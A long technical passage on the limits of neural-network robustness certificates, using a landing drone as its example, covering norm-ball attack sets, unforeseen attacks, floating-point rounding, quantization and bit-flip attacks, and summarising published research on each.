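A certificate's claim begins "for every x′ in S(x)", so someone must define S(x) before the proof can start. S(x) could be the set of all possible images, but then only a network that gives every image the same answer could be certified.

Ideally, the engineer would certify the network on the set of all images with the same true meaning as x. Around a photograph of an empty landing spot, this set would include every picture of an empty landing spot, in any light, from any height and with any harmless sticker on the ground. If the example drone's network correctly labelled one photograph from each of the three classes, and a proof covered the whole set around each photograph, the network would be right about every image that has a true label. But a verifier needs the set written as formulas. A formula that decides whether any given image belongs with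 the photograph of the empty spot is already a perfect classifier for "clear", so an engineer who had such formulas would not need the network.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for distances. It calls a distance measure aligned with the true labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a measure, the engineer could label every new frame correctly by keeping one labelled photograph per class and copying the label of the nearest one. Constructing the measure is therefore as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

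This result concerns a measure that works on any two images, so a verifier might get around it by using a program that generates the members of the set. Generating pictures of people is easier than recognising people in pictures, since graphics software can draw a person from a description without recognising anyone. But the proof would then depend on the program being able to draw every relevant scene, including ones with objects that nobody thought of putting on a lawn. As with the generated rain, the proof would cover only what the program can generate, so the program amounts to a very long list of scenes.

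Outside the list, the proof leaves everything open. The network may be right about all the other images or wrong about all of them.

This argument concerns only what the network does with the images it receives. A processor fault is a separate problem, and so is a false recording fed to a sound network.

### How far ordinary changes move an image

The largest radius for randomized smoothing in the earlier table was 1.91 in the ℓ2 norm, and certifying it required 100,000 unanimous votes. Simple arithmetic shows that a ball of this radius contains little of the drone's surroundings.

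Pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, so brightening all 150,528 of them by b puts the new image at a distance of b × √150,528, or about 388b, from the drone's original image. A passing cloud might brighten the image by roughly 0.1, for a distance of 38.8, or 20 times the certified radius. Turning a black patch of 32 × 32 pixels white changes 3,072 values by 1 each, so the distance is √3,072, or 55.4.

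The radius of 1.91 covers brightening the whole image by one of the 255 steps, but not by two. It covers one pixel turning from black to white, but not two pixels.

| Change to the drone's image | ℓ2 distance | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Small, faint person disappears | 1.2 | Yes |
| One step brighter everywhere | 1.5 | No |
| Small, clearly visible person disappears | 4.9 | Yes |
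| Random noise of five steps | 7.6 | No |
| Brightening by 0.1 | 38.8 | No |
| 32 × 32 patch from black to white | 55.4 | No, if it hides nothing important |

The person in the table takes up 10 × 20 pixels, or 600 values. The faint version differs from the ground by 0.05 in each value, and the clearly visible version differs by 0.2.

### Why a larger ball does not help

No radius can separate the harmless changes in the table from the harmful ones, because a ball large enough to contain the brightened image also contains the image from which the person has disappeared. If the engineer could certify the answer "person" out to a radius of 40, the network would be guaranteed to report a person in the image of the empty lawn.

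Even a radius of 1.91 is too large for the faint person. Suppose the network is certified to answer "clear" for every image within that radius of an image of the empty spot. The image with the faint person standing there is only 1.2 from the empty one, so the certificate guarantees that the network will call it "clear" too. A network that always detected this person therefore could not be certified at this radius.

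Tramèr and colleagues call such an image an invariance adversarial example, because its true label changes while the network's answer stays the same. In their two examples from ImageNet, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by 19 in the ℓ2 norm, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry changed it by 22. Random noise of the same size left both animals easy to recognise. Brightening an image of the drone's size by 0.1 would change it about twice as much as swapping the goldfinch for the pineapple.

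Such pairs also limit the certified radius. If a network labels both the goldfinch and the pineapple correctly, their certified balls cannot overlap, so the two radii can add up to at most 19. In the ℓ∞ norm, all images certified at radius 0.5 must have the same label, because their balls all contain the uniformly grey image with every value at 0.5, which lies within 0.5 of every possible image.

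Tramèr and colleagues then looked for invariance examples inside the balls of networks that other researchers had trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness at large radii. Their program took a digit, found the most similar digit of another class after small shifts and rotations, and altered the first to resemble the second as far as the radius allowed. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw an image agreed on a new label.

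At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, the program's alterations changed how people labeled 37 of 100 digits. One member of the team altered 50 digits by hand within the same radius, and 88% of those attacks succeeded.

One of the networks came with a proof that it kept its correct answer throughout this radius on at least 87% of the test images. On the program's 100 images, it returned the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of those images and 12% of the handmade ones. Although the proof was correct, many images within the radius no longer fit their original label.

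Networks trained to be more robust also did worse here than an undefended one. On images whose human label had changed at a radius of 0.4, the undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, and one trained against ℓ∞ attacks agreed 16% of the time. A radius of 0.4 is larger than the second network was trained for, but at 0.3, which was within its training radius, the figures were 33% and 0%.

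Tramèr and colleagues explain that such networks score well on ordinary test images because a tidy dataset contains clues that are reliable and hard to disturb. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, and small changes to each pixel barely affect that number. The clue works as long as the test digits are as neatly centred and upright as the training digits. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the networks agree with people more often, but the networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

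The result is a strong argument against ever larger balls, but a weaker one against the small balls now used for photographs. A radius of 0.4 is 102 of the 255 steps, while certified networks for colour images rarely go beyond eight. Tramèr and colleagues cite results in which a change of 16 steps could make a cat resemble a shower curtain, and one of 25 steps could reliably fool people labelling CIFAR-10 images. The standard radii are smaller than both. Small objects such as the faint person are the exception, because removing one takes only a small total change.

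### Tests with attacks that training left out

The broadest kind of adversarial example is any input with a clear true label that the network gets wrong, with no limit on distance. Researchers have used generative models to search for these unrestricted examples, but it is difficult to make this a fair test because the models can be unstable and it is hard to define which images they may produce. An easier test is to train a network against one kind of attack and try it on others.

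In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) evaluated 48 networks against eight attacks, mainly on 100 classes from ImageNet. Each network had been adversarially trained against only one of the attacks. The attacks included changes bounded by the usual norms, as well as warping the image, altering it in the compressed form that JPEG files use, and adding fog, snow or a striped texture. For each attack, an algorithm chose the most harmful details, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes.

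Their score compares a network with others trained specifically against the attack in question. If A(k) is the network's accuracy at attack strength k, and B(k) is the best accuracy that training against that attack achieved, then

score = 100 × (sum of A(k) over six strengths)/(sum of B(k) over the same strengths).

A score of 100 therefore means the network does as well as if its designers had known about the attack. The overall score for unforeseen attacks is the average over six attacks other than ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

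An undefended network scored 14.0 against unforeseen attacks. Training against ℓ∞ changes of up to four steps raised this score to 42.3. Increasing the limit to 32 steps raised the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the score against unforeseen attacks to 31.8. An engineer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen the 32-step network, even though it was less robust to unforeseen attacks than the four-step network.

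Training against ℓ2 changes worked better, with a score of up to 50.7. Adding ℓ∞ attacks doubled the computation and raised the score only to 50.9. So training against more kinds of attack does not necessarily help with attacks left out of the training.

In the snow attack, the flakes became lighter as the algorithm optimised the snowfall, yet they fooled the network more effectively than heavy random snow. Field trials can therefore miss this weakness, because a drone could fly through a whole winter of ordinary snow without mistakes and still be vulnerable to the attack.

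A much larger revision by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), again titled *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, has 19 attacks and uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Eight of the attacks form the main test, and a network may not train on any of them. A study with human viewers checked that the images remained recognisable at the chosen attack strength. The figures below are plain accuracies.

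| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Under ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Average under eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, undefended | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, trained against ℓ∞ | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, undefended | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

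The ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks averaged 10.0%, but its results varied widely by attack. It withstood a wood-grain pattern on 23.9% of images and an overlay of coloured polygons on 0.7%. The undefended ConvNeXt averaged almost twice as high, even though an ℓ∞ attack defeats it every time. Kaufmann and colleagues report that resistance to norm-ball attacks is correlated with resistance to other attacks. A network can still resist norm-ball attacks well and other attacks poorly, or the reverse.

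None of these networks has a certificate, and all were trained either adversarially or with no defence. Their results therefore show how poorly protection carries over from one attack to another in general, and a network trained for certification might do somewhat better or worse. The proof would not help, since all eight attacks can take an image far outside the small ball it covers.

Each attack in the benchmark defines an exact set of images, because it turns an image x and a short list of numbers δ into a new image A(x, δ), with a limit on the size of δ. An engineer could in principle extend her certificate to cover all 19 sets, but an attacker would then look for an attack outside them. Kang and colleagues describe this happening with online ads, where advertisers alter an ad's pixels to get past blockers that learned from the previous generation of ads.

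### Objects and words in the scene

Someone who attacks a drone from the ground has no access to the pixel values, but can put almost anything in front of the camera. The stickers on road signs described earlier are an example of this kind of attack. If the drone uses one of the newer networks that learn from images and text together, words painted on the landing spot may also influence the network's output.

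The size of a change to an image is a poor predictor of how writing in the image will affect a network. Letters that cover 400 pixels and differ from the background by 0.6 in every value move the image by 20.8, far outside a radius of 1.91, whatever they spell. The same letters scrambled would move the image just as far but would probably have less effect on a network that can read.

A patch certificate handles written text better than a norm-ball certificate does, because it allows any content within a region of limited size. But it requires the system's output to stay the same whatever the text is, which isn't always what the designers want. A drone should perhaps obey a sign that closes a landing site and ignore one that a stranger has put up to lure it down. The image may not show whether the sign is genuine, so an attack set made of images can't determine which signs the drone should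 obey.

### Stress tests on a neural interface

*When Certificates Fail*, a preprint from July 2026, applies both a formal check and stress tests to EEGNet, a small embedded network with 2,484 parameters. EEGNet uses electrical signals from the scalp to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. The study trained it on one recording session from each of nine people and tested it on another. Its average accuracy was 59.4%, compared with 25% for guessing.

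The formal check passed for every person and at every size of change, but accuracy fell to about 34% under an attack with an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and to 3% at a radius of 1. The preprint presents this as a case where the certificates pass while the task fails.

That description is misleading, because the check only confirms that the scores move by no more than the Lipschitz constant times the size of the input change. Any network with a correctly bounded constant passes, including one that an attacker can fool at will. A robustness certificate also requires the margin to be larger than √2 times that bound. The study applied this second condition, and no input met it at any radius above zero. The certified accuracy was therefore zero, and the attacks contradicted no certificate. Asking for certified accuracy from the start would have revealed that the network had no proven protection.

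The stress tests are more informative about changes outside the attack set. They imitate faults that a device might encounter in use, without an attacker.

| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered signals | 59.4% |
| Signals shifted in time by 32 samples | 57.7% |
| Channel dropout, severity 0.1 | 43.8% |
| Channel dropout, severity 0.5 | 30.7% |
| Strong random noise | 28.5% |
| Strong noise in one frequency band (high beta) | 27.6% |

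The worst of these faults did more damage than the attack at radius 0.25, and they lie much further from the original input. If one channel holds 1,000 samples with a typical size of 1, losing that channel moves the input by about 32. Even a valid certificate at radius 0.25 would not have covered a loose electrode, which is far more likely than an attack.

The exact figures may not carry over to other devices because the study covered only nine people and one type of signal. The study also added the faults after the signals had been filtered and rescaled, so a real device might respond differently.

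### Certificates for wrong answers

Cullen and colleagues warn that a frame can still receive a certificate after an attacker has altered it, even when the network's answer is wrong.

Suppose a person is standing on the landing spot, and an attacker's patterned sheet changes the image by a distance of 55 and makes the network output "clear". If the network also classifies all the noisy copies of this altered image as "clear", the drone obtains a certified radius of 1.91. The certificate is valid, but the original image, which the network would have classified as "person", is far outside that radius.

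If the attacker has moved the image by less than the certified radius, the certificate still shows that the attack did not change the answer given by the drone's network. Distance is the same in both directions, so the original image must lie inside the ball around the altered one, and the network would have given it the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, since the network could have been wrong about the original image as well.

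The certificate applies only if the attacker kept to the limit, and nothing in the frame shows whether they did. The choice of norm also matters. By Cullen and colleagues' formula for converting certificates between norms, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 covers an ℓ2 ball of radius only 8/255. An attacker who measures changes by their Euclidean length can therefore leave the certified set by changing a single pixel value by slightly more than 8/255.

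Cullen and colleagues also argue that a certificate is most reliable as a signal when it is missing, since a frame without one may deserve suspicion. On current networks, flagging every uncertified frame would cause many false alarms. At a radius of 8/255, the ordinary CNN-7 in Kaulen's benchmark correctly labels more than a fifth of all CIFAR-10 images without certifying them. Each of these unaltered images would raise an alarm.

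Certificates can help an attacker. Each one identifies a region where the network's answer does not change, so a search algorithm can skip that region and take longer steps. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend that only trusted people have access to certificates. This may be hard to arrange for a Lipschitz network, because anyone who knows its Lipschitz constant and can see its scores can calculate the radius with a single division.

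### The case for norm-ball certificates

One can still defend norm-ball certificates as a minimum requirement. A network that changes its answer when every pixel value changes by one step is unlikely to be reliable when someone changes the scene. If a small ball lies within a larger attack set, a network that fails on the ball also fails on the larger set. Requiring robustness on the ball therefore rejects only networks that would have failed anyway, provided that no perturbation in the ball changes the true label.

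This is a sound argument for testing against small changes, but it supports proofs less directly. One successful attack is enough to reject a network. A proof is useful for the networks that pass, because it removes the doubt that a stronger attack might have succeeded. That doubt is reasonable because later attacks have defeated many defences.

A second argument is that a certificate forces an attacker to make larger changes, which require more resources and are easier to notice. How much this helps depends on whether anyone is checking the input. A radiologist who examines the same scan as the network might notice a white square in it but would miss a change of one step per pixel, so a certificate against small changes covers attacks that she can't see. Nobody looks at the drone's frames as it lands, so the attacker loses nothing by using a large, obvious sheet, and the certificate rules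 out small changes that he had little reason to use.

Norm balls describe sensor noise and rounding in image compression well, because these usually change many values by a small amount and an engineer can measure how large the changes get. They also describe an attacker's changes well when another part of the system limits those changes, for instance when a separate check rejects any frame that differs too much from a trusted reference.

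The requirement also reduces ordinary accuracy, as the ImageNet test shows. Training against ℓ∞ attacks lowered the ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The ViT-base, trained the same way at half the radius, came within two points of the best network on unforeseen attacks and did far better than it on ℓ∞ attacks, but its ordinary accuracy was nine points lower. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for a device that faces both kinds of attack. However, the networks in this comparison differ in size and training data, and certified training usually reduces accuracy more than adversarial training does.

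Cullen and colleagues also argue that non-specialists will rely on certification results as the methods spread, so researchers cannot assume that everyone who uses the results will understand their limits. An engineer can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by listing, next to the certificate, the changes she tested but did not cover with a proof.

### Learning from an attacker whose methods are unknown

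So far the designer has had to describe the attack set. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) ask whether a learning algorithm could interact with an attacker instead of relying on that description. They find that it can under certain conditions, which show what such a guarantee would require.

In the most favourable version, the algorithm submits a classifier and a labelled image to a perfect attack oracle, which either returns an altered image from the set that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that none exists. The algorithm has no direct access to the set. Montasser and colleagues prove that it can learn a robust classifier from a given family for every possible set if and only if the family has a finite Littlestone dimension.

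This dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner, when the opponent chooses each example after seeing the learner's strategy but must keep all labels consistent with some classifier in the family. One example is the family of rules "answer 'person' if the average brightness is below t". If t can be any real number, the opponent can always pick a brightness between the values of t that are still possible, declare the learner's answer wrong, and repeat forever. The dimension is therefore infinite, even though the rule is so simple that an ordinary learner needs only a few examples. If brightness has 256 levels, there are only 257 rules, and the learner can choose its answers so that each mistake rules out at least half of those that remain. It then makes at most eight mistakes.

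A network stored in a computer also belongs to a finite family. With a million eight-bit weights, there are at most 2^8,000,000 different networks, so the dimension is at most eight million. The theorem applies, but that bound would permit millions of mistakes. The simplest method that achieves it takes a vote among all the networks still possible, which no computer could carry out. Montasser and colleagues call their methods "perhaps not easily implementable" at this stage.

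A more basic difficulty is that someone has to program the attack set into the oracle, which still requires writing the set down. The oracle also has to confirm that no successful attack exists, which is the task of a complete verifier and takes too long on large networks.

Montasser and colleagues therefore also consider an imperfect attacker that sometimes misses attacks that exist. The algorithm can guarantee a low error rate against this attacker's future attacks, as long as the attacker does not learn or change. An engineer could use this to protect the drone against a particular piece of attack software, but not against a person who studies the finished network and tries something new.

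In a third version, both the attacker and the network may adapt. Whenever an attack succeeds, the learner sees the altered image, finds out its true label and updates the classifier. The theory then gives an upper bound on the total number of successful attacks. A spam filter might work this way, since one unwanted message does little harm and users soon report it. But a successful attack on the drone could make it land on someone, and each update would produce a new network with no certificates.

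The guarantees for the two kinds of oracle are also statistical. With high probability, they limit how often the classifier errs on images from the same source as the training images. The guarantee for the adapting attacker limits how many attacks succeed, but not which images they succeed on. A certificate covers every image in the attack set around a particular input.

Another approach lets the classifier decline to answer. Montasser and colleagues describe a method that Goldwasser and others published in 2020, which accepts arbitrary test images, including ones an unknown attacker has chosen. It guarantees few errors on those images and few refusals on normal ones. However, it needs a batch of test images before it answers any of them, while the drone has to decide about each frame within 50 milliseconds. It may also refuse to answer on most of the attacked images, in which case something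 other than the network has to decide whether the drone lands.

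## Carrying the certificate over to the target processor

Even inside its attack set, a certificate holds only for the function the verifier analysed. That function is usually a formula over exact real numbers, whereas the example drone runs a compiled program that rounds after nearly every operation. To rely on the proof in flight, an engineer has to show that the program gives the same answers as the formula throughout the attack set, and that nothing alters the program or its weights afterwards.

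### How rounding changes a sum

Single-precision floating point, the default format in the main machine-learning libraries, keeps 24 significant binary digits. Above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can represent only every second whole number. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again, and

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0.

Double precision keeps 53 binary digits and correctly computes (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ as 1. Single precision keeps only 24, so it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴ and gives 0. It gives 1 if the processor subtracts first, since (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1. The result of a sum thus depends on both the number format and the order of the additions.

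A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the order of addition depends on the software library, the chip and the number of cores sharing the work. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, note that libraries also use different algorithms for convolutions, with different rounding errors. ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, does not record these choices, so two devices that load the same file can compute slightly different functions.

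Rounding can also break a property that a proof relies on. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows, but in single precision an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. Single-precision numbers are spaced twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it, so when 1 is added to the second input, the denominator rounds up by enough to lower the quotient.

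### Early attacks on certificates

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that floating-point errors can make a verifier's claims false, and gave an efficient method for finding counterexamples to the proofs of two verifiers. The method searches for images whose distance from a change of class is almost exactly the certified distance, because even a tiny error can then make the proof wrong.

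Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked classifiers that nobody had tampered with. They exploited rounding errors that can make the calculated certified radius slightly too large. Their search found adversarial examples inside the radius for more than 50% of inputs to random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier of MNIST digits, and up to 15% for a neural network. For these rates, they measured the size of each change to an input in ordinary floating point, which can round the size down. Under a stricter measurement, the rates were lower but still above zero.

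Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably fix the rounding error. Jin and colleagues found that the error ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 10³, depending on the model and the data, and that some attacks still worked after they subtracted 0.1. They recommend rounded interval arithmetic instead, in which the verifier keeps a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, and reports the lower bound of the radius. This accounts for rounding in the verifier but not on the device.

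### Theoretical and practical soundness

In 2025, Attila Szász and colleagues distinguished theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain the output the device actually produces, in whatever precision and order of operations it uses.

The sum above shows how a verifier can have the first property without the second. A verifier working in double precision can correctly report that the result lies in the interval [1, 1]. A single-precision device computes 0, which is outside that interval, so a mathematically correct proof that the result exceeds 0.5 would not hold on the drone.

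Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently in different computing environments, and misled every verifier they tested. The accuracy of one MNIST network fell from 98.11% in one environment to 0.11% in another. Guessing would score about 10%, so the second figure reflects deliberate sabotage rather than accumulated small errors. Running a few test images on the real device would reveal this collapse, but altered behaviour that appears only on rare inputs would be much harder to find.

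*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* examines how much rounding matters for networks that nobody has sabotaged. Its author, Toby Murray, attacked the certificates of a program that calculates in exact fractions and has been proved correct. On three ordinary image classifiers running in single precision, he found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii the networks were designed for, a search through images with the usual 256 levels per colour found none. In half precision, a 16-bit format common on small accelerators, the false certificates reached radii of 0.009, which is more than two of those 256 levels.

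Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors became about a million times larger, while the Lipschitz constants stayed the same. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found another image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. On the CIFAR-10 network, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The search could miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

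The risk therefore depends a good deal on where the weights came from. Rounding is probably a minor concern for an engineer who trained the network herself and runs it in single precision. If a supplier delivered the weights, or someone could have changed them in transit, a certificate that assumes exact arithmetic is not enough, because a sabotaged network can receive the same certificate as an untampered one.

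### Including rounding in the proof

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot account for rounding on the device. Two inputs may be arbitrarily close together and still fall on different sides of a rounding threshold, which moves the output by a fixed amount. Murray therefore adds a separate term. For each rival class j, the margin over that class must satisfy

margin over j > L_j·ε + E_j,

where L_j limits how fast this margin can change and E_j bounds the rounding errors in the margin, both at x and at every other input in the ball. The second bound can be pessimistic, so he also runs the network in double precision before deployment and uses the measured values to tighten it.

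The table gives certified accuracies at ℓ2 radii of 0.3 for MNIST and EMNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Exact arithmetic | Single precision | Single precision, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

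CIFAR-10 loses the most because rounding errors grow with the Euclidean length of the input, and its images are about 200 times as long as the certified radius. Another character dataset, whose images are only 35 times as long as the radius, lost just over one percentage point with the same architecture. The example drone's images have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10's, which makes them about seven times as long. At the same radius, rounding would probably take up an even larger part of the margin.

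Double precision eliminates the loss of certified robustness on these networks, but many embedded processors run it slowly or don't support it. The method certifies nothing in half precision.

GPUPoly, the other verifier in Murray's comparison, lost more certified accuracy. Its score on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.26% to 3.00% once it allowed for single-precision rounding errors, even though the comparison undercounted them. Most verifiers avoid this loss by assuming exact arithmetic. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA, nnenum and NNV among them, so most of the competition's proofs are about idealized networks that make no rounding errors.

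Murray's method so far handles fully connected ReLU networks on processors that follow the standard rounding rules. It excludes chips that fuse several operations into one or use their own number formats, as accelerators for embedded devices often do. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the separate implementation that produced these figures.

### Verifying the program code

The most direct way to close the gap is to verify the C code that runs on the device. General-purpose software verifiers account for rounding, overflow and memory access, and engineers use them on industrial programs. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code for which the correct verdict was known. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest.

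The largest networks had 170,000 parameters, and the tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Some of the trouble came from functions such as tanh, whose results depend on which math library the program uses. Supplying explicit code for these functions helped little. Manino and colleagues conclude that the tools are not ready for whole networks, although a few may be useful for testing single activation functions or layers.

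### Converting the network to 8-bit integers

Many embedded devices run a quantized network, which stores weights as small integers, usually of 8 bits. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, describe the common symmetric scheme. It divides each weight w by a step size Δ and rounds to the nearest integer,

q = round(w/Δ), with Δ = (largest absolute value in the layer)/127.

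If the largest value is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and a weight of 0.536 becomes the integer 54, which stands for 0.54. Storing the weights this way takes a quarter of the space that single precision needs, but it replaces the verified network with a different one.

The two-neuron network from the discussion of verifiers shows how rounding on the processor can invalidate a certificate. Its margin was y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.05, and the proof gave a minimum of 0.05 at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.1. Suppose the processor stores each neuron's output only in steps of 0.25. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.1, the first neuron's output of 0.1 becomes 0, so the margin is −0.05 and the answer changes. A test on the unaltered input, at the centre of the rectangle, would not reveal this error, because the first neuron's output of 0.4 becomes 0.5 there and the margin is 0.45.

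With 255 steps between 0 and 0.7, each output would be off by at most 0.0014, far too little to eliminate a margin of 0.05. More generally, if every score on the device stays within E of the verified network's score throughout the attack set, the margin shrinks by at most 2E, so the certificate carries over wherever the verified lower bound on the margin is above 2E. But comparing the two networks on test images only estimates E, because the largest difference may occur on an untested image.

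In deeper networks, the errors can grow from layer to layer. In an experiment from *Defensive Quantization* (2019), accuracy on unaltered images stayed almost the same until the network was reduced to 4 bits, but accuracy under attack had already fallen by up to 25.3% at 5 bits. Rounding removes a small change unless it crosses a threshold, in which case rounding enlarges it to a whole step. With steps of 0.25, a change from 0.12 to 0.13 becomes a change from 0 to 0.25. Later layers can enlarge it further.

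### Exact proofs about integer networks

An engineer can avoid the comparison by verifying the integer network itself, though this may be harder in theory. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that exact verification of such networks is PSPACE-hard when the property is a formula about individual bits. Verifying ReLU networks in exact arithmetic is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is a larger class than NP.

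The theorem treats the width of the numbers as part of the input, and a short description can specify enormously wide numbers. With a fixed width of 8 or 32 bits, a proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network once, so the search for one stays within NP. The drone's engineer therefore does not face a harder class of problem, although the known methods can still take exponentially long. Mistry, Saha and Biswas's *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* encodes the integer network bit for bit as constraints for a mixed-integer solver. The method is intended for safety-critical systems whose processors have only integer arithmetic. Their tool solved more problems than earlier SMT methods on most of their benchmarks, and took about a tenth of the time on problems that both solved.

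Integers also have an advantage for proofs. As long as no sum exceeds the range of its register, integer addition is exact, so its order does not matter and every processor gets the same result. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) identifies the design of the accumulator, the register that holds the running sum, as the deciding factor for whether platforms agree. If inputs lie between 0 and 255 and the accumulator has 32 bits, overflow is impossible when

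255 × (sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights) < 2³¹,

leaving out the constant that the neuron adds. Even if every weight has the largest possible size, 128, this holds for up to 65,793 inputs. Most convolutions combine far fewer values than that, but a neuron connected directly to all 150,528 values of the drone's image would need an individual check.

The rule fails on some x86 processors for an instruction that first adds products in pairs and limits each pair's sum to the 16-bit range, −32,768 to 32,767. For example, two products of 255 × 127 = 32,385 and two of −32,385 should add up to zero. If the instruction pairs the two positive products, it limits their sum of 64,770 to 32,767 and the negative pair's sum to −32,768, so the total is −1. Pairing each positive product with a negative one gives the correct zero. An error of 1 is harmless here, but with two positive products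 alone, the instruction loses almost half of the sum.

"8-bit network" can also mean that the device stores the weights as integers but converts them back to floating point for the calculation, as Zhang and colleagues assume. This saves memory, but the result again depends on the order of operations and on rounding. Even a network that multiplies integers has to rescale each sum before the next layer, and that step must also use a fixed integer rule to keep the calculation exact.

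With some compilers, users cannot see what the finished program does. *ProCerDCL* (2026) tests such programs, including 8-bit ones produced by Nvidia's TensorRT, by running them on randomly perturbed inputs and drawing a statistical conclusion. It reached a verdict on 199 of 200 TensorRT test cases. In 12,000 runs with known answers, it gave one wrong verdict. But deliberate attacks on the same TensorRT programs succeeded against 55.3% and 65.3% of inputs. A low rate of changed answers under random perturbation is useful for finding compiler errors, but most images can still have an adversarial example nearby.

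### Changed bits in memory

A proof about the frozen integer program still assumes that its weights do not change. But memory cells can fail on their own, and an attacker can sometimes flip bits in memory they cannot access. The best-known technique, Rowhammer, repeatedly reads neighbouring rows of a memory chip until charge leaks between them. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) distinguishes random faults, such as a cell stuck at zero or one, from flips that an attacker chooses for their effect. A network that tolerates many random faults may still fail after very few chosen flips.

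Quantization limits how much one bit flip can change a weight. In single precision, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An 8-bit integer can change by at most 128 steps, for example from 85 to −43 when its sign bit flips. That may still be enough to change the network's answer, and Zhang and colleagues cite work in which an attacker needed only one well-chosen flip on average.

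The tool BFAVerifier proves that no bit flip within a stated limit changes the network's answer for any input in a given region. For example, flipping one bit of the weight 85 can produce −43, 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93 or 117. The tool replaces the weight with the interval from −43 to 117 and bounds the network's output using an extended form of DeepPoly's linear relaxation. The bound may be too loose because the interval also contains values that no single flip can produce, so the tool can split the interval. It does this for each weight in turn and passes the unresolved ones to a mixed-integer solver, which makes the method complete. BFAVerifier was up to 30 times as fast as verifying a separate network for every possible flip.

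Zhang and colleagues tested it on MNIST and ACAS Xu networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, weights of 4 to 8 bits, and one to four flipped bits, all in the same parameter. They proved most of the networks in their benchmark safe within these limits. Checking a drone network with a million weights would take 28 hours per image, even at a tenth of a second per weight. An attacker who could flip one bit in each of two weights would have 3.2 × 10¹³ possible combinations.

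Zhang and colleagues justify the one-parameter limit by arguing that flipping several chosen bits takes a long time and rarely succeeds in practice. They leave out stronger attackers who can change the memory directly. The proof also assumes that the step sizes stay intact. A device that stores them in floating point remains vulnerable, because a single flip there can rescale every weight in a layer. Flips can also hit the program itself, which a proof about weights does not cover. According to *ObfusBFA* (2025), one changed bit in a shared software library can disrupt every network that uses it.

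For a network the size of the drone's, detecting changed bits is more practical than proving them harmless. Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit flips, and the device can regularly recompute a checksum over the weights, the step sizes and the program code. A flip that occurs just after one check can affect every decision until the next, so the safety argument should include the interval between checks.

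### Worst-case execution time and generated code

A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on a given processor, over all permitted inputs and hardware states. The example drone needs a proven upper bound on this time to be sure of meeting its deadline. Vidot and colleagues class such constraints as a classical implementation concern, so the problem did not originate with machine learning.

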